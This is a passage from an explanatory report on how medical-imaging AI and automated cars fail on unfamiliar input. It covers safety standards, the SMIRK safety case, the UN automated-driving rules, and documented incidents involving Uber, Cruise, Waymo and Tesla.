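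| Main weakness | The radiologist may trust the low scores | The doctor may have no reason to doubt the report |

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes the second design for the United Kingdom, including the option to request a review. The argument for it is strong because the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. That wait can also harm a patient with ordinary pneumonia. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) adds that only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease, and that radiologists who read mostly normal images may miss more abnormalities.

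Radiologists are also an imperfect safeguard. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reports that reviewers found missed findings in 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports and 18.5% of their ratings of AI drafts. Even with similar averages, radiologists and AI can make different errors. For example, a radiologist may recognise the cyst from a textbook, whereas this software has no label for it.

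How much the radiologist helps depends on whether he or she still searches the whole image, despite the over-reliance on automation that Parasuraman and Manzey found. Such software does influence clinicians. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* also describes a Spanish before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients, in which general practitioners detected significantly more retinopathy with the help of an AI tool. This influence helps when the tool is right, but with the cyst it would push the radiologist towards the wrong answer. Showing the software's result only after the radiologist has recorded a first opinion would protect against this, but it would also reduce the time saved.

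The obvious protection in the second design is a deferral rule, under which the software reports an X-ray as normal only if its confidence is high and otherwise passes it to a radiologist. Such a rule can fail. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests on brain scans, the network's outputs for "cognitively normal" were nearly identical on familiar scans and on scans with stroke lesions, which were absent from its training data, so a confidence threshold could not have separated the two groups. Feature distances did much better, but the stroke and tumour images came from other collections, so scanner differences may explain part of that success. On present evidence, a deferral rule would be more likely to catch an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine than one showing the cyst.

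### Recall records

Failures of this kind are hard to find in official records. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that 78% of the AI devices cleared by the FDA are for radiology. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%), half of them within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a recall. This is consistent with weak testing leaving faults for hospitals to discover, although devices with and without studies may also differ in other ways.

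The records don't show how many recalls involved unfamiliar images. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) sorts recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave: diagnostic or measurement errors, delay or loss of function, physical hazards, biochemical hazards, and changes after release. A network that missed collapsed lungs on a new X-ray machine would fall under diagnostic errors, together with ordinary programming mistakes.

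A low recall rate is also weak evidence that such failures are rare, because a hospital may never connect a late diagnosis with the software, and so never file an adverse-event report. To establish that the X-ray was out of distribution, even with a report, an investigator would need the image, the software's scores, the X-ray machine's settings and a description of the training data, some held by the hospital and the rest by the manufacturer.

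Hospitals could search for misses directly by having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software cleared. But if a disease appears on one cleared X-ray in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

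## Standards and approval rules for automated driving

Carmakers use four main standards to argue that an automated car is safe, and none of them is law in itself. Governments decide whether a company may sell the car, and they differ on whether anyone outside the company must check the safety argument first. A new United Nations regulation would make such a check compulsory in many countries, but it can't enter into force before late January 2027.

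### Dividing up the causes of harm

Suppose an automated car approaches a man carrying a door across the road. The door hides his upper body, and no training image shows anyone like him. The car could hit him for several reasons, and different standards deal with them.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). ISO 21448, or SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers harm that occurs even though every part works as built. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives insufficient perception of the environment as one cause of such harm, and most out-of-distribution (OOD) failures fall under ISO 21448.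 The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It sets no detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Instead, it gives developers principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

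UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists topics that the safety case must address but doesn't set a minimum level of performance for the car.

| Standard | Covers | Why the car might hit the man |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | A memory error deletes the detector's output |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault | The detector works as built but doesn't recognise him |
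| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both kinds of cause, in AI elements | The developer never checked the training data for people carrying large objects |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole vehicle | The argument omits people whom the detector doesn't recognise |

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. This gives four areas:

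| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Tests show that the detector misses pedestrians in low sun on a wet road |
| **Unknown** | Someone crosses in a dinosaur costume, and the detector happens to recognise a person | The man with the door |

An OOD input can fall into any of the four areas. The aim is to shrink the two hazardous ones. If a test driver reports the man with the door, the scenario becomes known, and engineers can retrain the network or add another sensor.

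In Borg and colleagues' summary of the process, developers first look for conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour and test the car under the known ones. They then search for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate how likely the car is to meet one they haven't found. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process.

That estimate has the same limits as any other test result. If a developer drives three million kilometres without finding a new hazardous scenario, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one such scenario per million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres a year could still meet up to 1,500 a year.

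### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies the specification to an example network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

Engineers start with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and derive the network's safety requirements from it. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the network can miss it in some of them. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must also report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one. At ten frames per second, a 1% false-detection rate would mean 360 false detections an hour, so the software that combines frames has to remove nearly all of them.

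Hawkins then turns these requirements into a measure that developers can use in training. The measure is mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. The network must score at least 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. A combined score makes networks easy to compare, but fewer false detections can offset more missed signs. Developers therefore have to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements.

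The data are about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes, although the car is for the United Kingdom. The developers remove signs that the UK doesn't use, merge rare warnings about wildlife into one class, and create artificial rain, fog and glare. One requirement is that the data include every viable combination of the listed conditions. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if the data must include all of them for each of the 43 classes. Even if half of these can't occur, the original collection has on average fewer than two images for each remaining combination.

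One architectural measure is software that checks images before they reach the network. It can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and a rejection can send the car to a safe state. This is the example's only defence against unfamiliar input during operation. A sharp image of a lorry with a stop sign printed on its back would pass the check.

The developers then train many networks, keep those that meet the requirements, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. A separate team tests it on difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The network keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that if real fog can be thicker than that, the car might have to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

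Each step supplies evidence for a claim in the assurance argument, from "the requirements are right" to "the network meets them on independent data". The example ends before the car goes into service, but ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on operation, which covers collecting data from the field, periodically re-evaluating the argument, and retraining and re-approving the network. A developer can learn about the lorry from field data if the car records the false stop and someone examines it.

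### SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the neural-network component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the evidence into 34 items. They limited the operational design domain to rural roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

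When radar shows that the car will hit an object in less than four seconds (about 78 metres away at top speed), SMIRK uses a neural network to look for a pedestrian in the camera image. If the network finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image inside the bounding box around the pedestrian resembles the training data. If the autoencoder's reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and doesn't brake.

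This choice follows from the hazard analysis. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake. If it brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, the driver can't prevent it, and a car behind may crash into theirs. The system therefore has to reject input that doesn't resemble its training data. In a driverless car, doing nothing would be the wrong response to such input, because nobody else would brake.

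The training images showed three simulated adults in casual or business clothes. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, and on cubes and pyramids, which should not trigger braking.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
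| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK fails the requirement on false detections without its out-of-distribution detector. Adding the detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, and the system rejected every cube and pyramid. But the number of images with missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, though the 2.3% in the last row meets only the looser of the two limits.

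A more serious problem is that about 92% of the additional misses were images of the road worker, the only man in this test set. The OOD detector correctly classified him as unlike the people in the training images, so the system did not brake for him in these images. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If he appears in a third of the images at that range, as the test design implies, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of them. That is above the 7% limit, which the system meets only on average.

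SMIRK did better in complete driving scenarios. Borg and colleagues used pairwise coverage to cut 2,430 possible combinations of conditions to 25. The system braked in all 25, including four with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

Borg and colleagues are open about several gaps:

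- The autoencoder can't reliably distinguish shapes from pedestrians at close range, so SMIRK switches it off below 10 metres.
- The share of partly hidden pedestrians that the system finds drops from 84% to 78% with the OOD detector.
- The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a person lying on the road is outside them.
- Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it, so the tests contain few kinds of object that could be mistaken for a person.
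- All the simple shapes have the same simplified radar signature.

They also ran the autoencoder on the whole image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the simple shapes barely affected the score, for the same reason that the small drone barely affected it in the earlier example.

### What the UN adopted

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, is the UN body in which countries agree on technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. The two sets have largely the same technical content but different legal effects.

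UN Regulation 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the members of the European Union. Under it, a national authority approves a vehicle type, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. These countries can write it into national law, and *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that they can choose between government approval and self-certification.

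A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month for the new rules to enter into force.

The rules require an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. To show this, the manufacturer has to provide several kinds of evidence:

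| Element | What the manufacturer must do | Use for unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Pass an audit of how it manages safety from development to the end of service | Show who investigates a surprise and who can stop the fleet |
| Safety case | Support its safety claims with arguments and evidence | Explain what happens if the network doesn't recognise something |
| Testing | Use simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that the test methods are credible | Include rare objects, and show that simulated ones are realistic |
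| In-service reporting | Monitor the cars and report critical and significant occurrences | Reveal scenes that no test contained |
| Data storage | Record safety-relevant data in the car | Help investigators reconstruct the scene |

According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks. How well an approval covers OOD inputs will therefore depend heavily on what assessors ask about the safety case.

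Reporting also depends on what the car can measure. In October 2026 the European Commission presented possible warning signs of unsafe driving, which it had tested on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Measuring this distance could reveal a car that often follows too closely. But if a car calculates distances only to objects its network has detected, it will record nothing unusual when it fails to detect the man with the door and narrowly misses him.

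### The duty to reach a minimal risk condition

If an automated car can't continue safely, it must reach a minimal risk condition, usually a controlled stop. The new UN rules call this a "mitigated risk condition" instead, which makes sense because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

The rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from systems that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT, the first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person is absent or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. A driverless system must do so without anyone's help.

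Under the older UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts its own stopping manoeuvre. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed more than 25 seconds. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety organisation have proposed that under the new rules, a car should go straight to the mitigated risk condition if there isn't enough time for a handover.

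This duty helps only if the car detects that something is wrong. A British discussion paper from September 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, lists collisions, faults, remote shutdown, leaving the ODD and failed handovers as reasons to enter the condition. An unfamiliar object inside the ODD isn't on the list. If the pedestrian detector misses the man with the door and no monitor raises an alarm, nothing triggers a stop. The paper also includes questions about what should happen after the car enters the condition, including whether the automated driving feature should switch itself off.

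### Approval in four jurisdictions

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, so the European Union did not have to wait for UN rules. Elsewhere, the rules differ most in what happens before a car goes on sale.

| | Before the car goes on public roads | Once it is in service |
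|---|---|---|
| European Union | An authority approves the type of vehicle | The manufacturer monitors and reports; authorities can act against unsafe vehicles |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself; some states require a permit | Crash reports, federal investigations and recalls |
| United Kingdom, under the 2024 Act | The government authorises the vehicle and a company takes responsibility for it | Continuing duties for the company, and inspectors who investigate incidents |
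| China | The industry ministry admits the model, so far through limited pilots | Monitoring within the pilots, recalls, and approval of updates to automated driving functions |

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things such as brakes and airbags. No federal agency has to approve the driving software first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a defect and order a recall if it poses an unreasonable risk, and the remedy is often a software update. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving, though NHTSA narrowed this requirement in 2025. They don't have to report near misses, such as when a pedestrian jumps clear of a car that hasn't detected him.

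NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and safety management. The guidance is voluntary, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. The United States supported the UN rules, but a country that votes for a global technical regulation only has to consider adopting it.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle needs a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is in control. Withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false information can be a crime. This gives a company a strong reason to disclose weaknesses, but only those it has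 discovered. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027.

China has introduced automated driving through pilots. In December 2025 its industry ministry admitted two car models that can drive themselves under limited conditions on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. A month later, China's representative told a UN working group that the country's regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions. Manufacturers need approval before they add or update automated driving functions remotely, which is a useful safeguard when an update contains a retrained network.

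### Who checks the developer

The main objection to this system is that developers do most of the checking themselves. The four standards are voluntary, and a developer that follows them chooses many of its own limits and tests. Even under the UN regulation, the manufacturer writes the safety case that the authority assesses.

SMIRK shows how much can depend on those choices. The same test result passes with a limit of 3% but fails with a limit of 1%, and an acceptable average hides the problem with the road worker. Outsiders can see this because Borg and colleagues published their requirements and results in detail, which companies rarely do. Even in this research project, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most records of who had contributed what.

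The UN rules also have gaps. A British paper identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that the regulation provides no specific way to assess. Another, on approving a supplier's driving system separately from the car, warns that suppliers might withhold information. The carmaker might then not know which kinds of pedestrian were missing from the training data. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving. Such a model may have no separate pedestrian detector for which an assessor could require a 93% detection rate. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive proof that the technology works.

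Defenders of this approach reply that a regulator can't write one test for every kind of automated vehicle. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated-driving safety, praises the rules for not prescribing a technology or a particular use. A fixed test would also protect poorly against unfamiliar input, because developers could train their networks on the scenes it contains. To make a safety case, developers must look for hazards that the regulator hasn't thought of, and under the UN regulation they can't approve their own work.

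This is a good argument for safety cases, but it doesn't justify letting each developer decide how many pedestrians its network may miss. An authority could set minimum detection rates for particular groups, such as children and road workers, and use secret images to test whether each network meets them. It could repeat the test after every update.

A recent Dutch proposal would instead have authorities examine how a company manages its AI, including data, testing and monitoring, without requiring special tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. Manufacturers could then correct a dangerous weakness quickly, but a retrained network could also reach the road before anyone outside the company had checked whether it still detected the people that the previous version did.

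## Unfamiliar scenes on public roads

Investigators and companies have documented several cases in which automated cars met scenes their developers had not prepared them for. In some, perception failed and the car did not recognise what was there. In others, the car recognised the scene well enough, but planning failed and it chose the wrong action. An OOD detector or more training images may help a car that mistakes a person for an object, but they do little for one that detects floodwater and drives into it.

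### Two early collisions

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 43 mph with a test operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its *Vehicle Automation Report* and *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

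| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Kept its speed |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving (lidar) | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Kept its speed |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Held back any reaction for one second |
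| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

The sensors worked, and the car had enough time to stop. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needed about 37 metres, which it covered in 1.9 seconds at its travelling speed. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and whenever its classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions. The perception failure thus led to a prediction failure, as the software could not work out that she was walking into the car's lane. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the NTSB as writing that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

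The fallback failed separately. Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. According to Streetsblog (2018), it had also disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. That left emergency braking to the operator, who had been looking at her phone.

In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, harmed a woman in San Francisco by carrying out its fallback. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera showed her legs but the software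 neither classified nor tracked them.

The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. This would have been the right response after most minor collisions, but the choice depended on the same perception system that had just lost track of a person. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

### A city without traffic lights

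Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, now runs a far larger fleet than Cruise did. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

The software was already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and a backlog formed. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager later testified that the cars had handled the early stages but that the remote checks became a problem towards evening.

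*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the outage. Only 829 cars were in the area, so many must have stalled more than once. Some stopped in the middle of intersections. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) lists 63 manual retrievals and an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

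Koopman, Kane and Black used a city-wide failure of traffic lights in 2019 as an example of an event that could affect many automated cars at once. Such an event strains any fallback the cars share, because many of them may need it at the same time.

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and each needs remote help once every four hours, for a total of 200 requests an hour. If each request takes one minute, five agents can answer 300 an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly number typically varies by about 14 (the square root of 200), so it would practically never reach 300 by chance, and five agents would seem to be plenty.

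Then the lights fail. Each car reaches ten dark intersections an hour and asks for confirmation at one of them. The fleet's requests rise from 200 to 1,000 an hour, and a queue forms. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the number of moving cars, $M$, generates only as many requests as the agents can answer:

$$1.25 \times M = 300 \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = 240$$

The other 560 cars are standing still, and a new request takes almost two hours to reach an agent. Preventing the queue would require at least 17 agents, more than three times the normal staff, to be on duty before the power failed.

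The company could also have its cars request confirmation less often. If they did so at one dark intersection in 100, the total would be 280 requests an hour and five agents would be enough. Waymo is taking a similar approach by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It acknowledged that its confirmation rules dated from early deployment and no longer suited the size of the fleet. The drawback is that people check fewer crossings and so may catch fewer of the software's errors.

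The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A single event could therefore leave cars needing remote help and unable to get it, and more staff would not have helped any car that had lost its connection.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars stalled because of an "operational management failure", not a failure of the software in the cars. That fits the evidence on perception, since Waymo's cars generally recognised the dark lights. But software determined that a car should wait in the road for an answer, so the distinction is less clear than the phrase suggests. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, objects to cars waiting this way. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* calls for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. On his reading, a car awaiting remote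 help must meanwhile keep moving safely or reach such a condition. Stopping in an active traffic lane might protect the passengers but still block a fire engine.

### School buses and a wrong answer

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped as required and then drove on while children could still be crossing.

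Waymo explained in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that the cause was a planning failure. Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to get out of the way. The car had detected the bus correctly, so a check for unfamiliar images would not have caught the error.

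Waymo identified the behaviour in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. On 24 November, NHTSA asked whether the fix was in place, because the Austin school district had by then documented 19 violations (Topka, 2025, email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

The violations continued, and in at least one the remote-assistance fallback was at fault. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus, so human drivers made the same mistake.

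The car stopped and referred the case to a person, as safety engineers want a system to do when it is uncertain. But the person's answer was wrong, and during the power cut the answers had come too late. A safety case that relies on remote assistance therefore needs an error rate for the remote agents as well as for the network, measured on the ambiguous scenes the agents actually receive.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo completed the update. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March. If so, a later change may have worked,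 though citations reflect only the violations that someone recorded and pursued.

### Floods and closed lanes

Waymo filed four more recalls between May and November 2026. The table follows the company's descriptions of them.

| Month | Scene | What the car did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Flooded road with a 40 mph limit | Detected the water and slowed down, but did not stop | Keep cars away from roads at risk of flooding |
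| July | Freeway construction zones | Failed to recognise the zone, or gave priority to avoiding other hazards | Software update and better information about planned closures |
| November | Closed freeway lanes | Entered the lanes | No freeway trips |
| November | Police directing traffic by hand | Did not stay stopped | Software update |

The flood case was a planning failure. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and then drove on at reduced speed. The company responded by using weather controls and map changes to narrow the conditions in which its cars may operate. This works even if the software still misjudges water, because a forecast can show that a flood is likely before any camera detects one.

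Errors in construction zones are harder to classify. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks because they failed to recognise the signs, a perception failure. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May errors to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone; the company had all the recordings but did not assign the errors to one cause or the other.

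These cases were also correlated. Seven cars with the same software can all make the same error at the same roadworks until someone stops the fleet, whereas most human drivers read a line of cones correctly and those who misread it do so for different reasons.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events and again in May, updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. Its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. No one was hurt. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then ended freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo issues double safety recall days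 after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company's two November recalls followed within days. They appear to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

One would expect this sequence if closures come in many forms and each repair covers only some of them. It doesn't prove that, because the June update may also have contained an ordinary mistake. Either way, the update had passed Waymo's own checks before the cars returned to the freeway.

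### When the driver is the fallback

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD can warn the driver when its cameras become unreliable, provided it detects the problem, whereas a driverless car has to reach a safe state on its own.

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) describes the problem as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". It lists nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver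 until immediately before impact. The conditions were ordinary, such as sun glare and fog, and Tesla may have under-reported similar crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Low sun is a case of covariate shift, and the suspected defect is in the runtime monitor. The network may well fail to detect a car ahead in low sun, as a human driver can, but this becomes a hazard because the system does not alert the driver to look harder. At 65 mph, an alert one second before a collision leaves 29 metres, and many drivers need several seconds to take over even when they are not distracted. Glare can also impair the driver's vision and the camera at the same time, so the driver is not a fully independent check when one is most needed.

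Radar would be more independent because sunlight does not affect it. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to hand over records connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" (快科技, *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, 2026). The agency is also examining Tesla's 2024 decision to change the degradation alert from red to yellow and remove its sound, leaving an alert that a driver squinting into the sun can easily miss.

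Driverless operation doesn't rely on a driver who may be inattentive, but the system must detect for itself when to stop. On the flooded road, the Waymo car only slowed down. An attentive driver could have braked, but the car was empty. Driverless operation also makes investigation easier, because Waymo owns its cars and their recordings. It can restrict the whole fleet within hours, as it did on the day of the flood. Tesla's cars belong to millions of people, who can go on using FSD in fog while NHTSA gathers evidence.

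### Crash rates and rare scenes

Even so, driverless cars do not necessarily crash more often than people do. Rivers reports that Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took human crash rates from police records for the same areas and adjusted them for the streets where the fleet drives. Compared with this benchmark, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

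Serious crashes are rare, so such estimates are less precise than they look. An 85% reduction could mean two crashes where human drivers would have had 13, and with counts that small the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 98%. Even the lower end would be a large improvement. However, the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, and a sober driver in a new car is harder to beat. The company also chose the benchmark and the adjustments, although outsiders can check much of the work against public crash reports.

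Estimating the death rate takes far more driving. In December 2025, Waymo gave its total as more than 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even 100 million miles without a death would only support an upper bound of three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The fleet has driven much further since then, but its software has also changed. The school-bus error is a real example of Koopman's objection that an update can invalidate earlier miles. It first appeared with a single release, so tens of millions of miles on older versions could not have revealed it.

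A crash rate also leaves out most of the events in this section. The violations in the first school-bus recall and the 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, and crash data don't include delays to ambulances. A hazardous behaviour can also go uncounted for a long time because luck and other people's caution prevent crashes.

When rare scenes do cause crashes, the average can hide them. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 0.01, which is 95% fewer. Now suppose that one mile in 100,000 runs through a type of roadworks where the fleet has a serious crash every 1,000 miles. That adds

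$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} = 0.01$$

serious crashes per million miles. The fleet would be 5,000 times as dangerous there as an average human driver is overall, and its record would still show 90% fewer serious crashes. For passengers and other road users as a whole, that would be an excellent trade. The road workers would see it differently, and so should a regulator who has to decide whether the cars may use that freeway.

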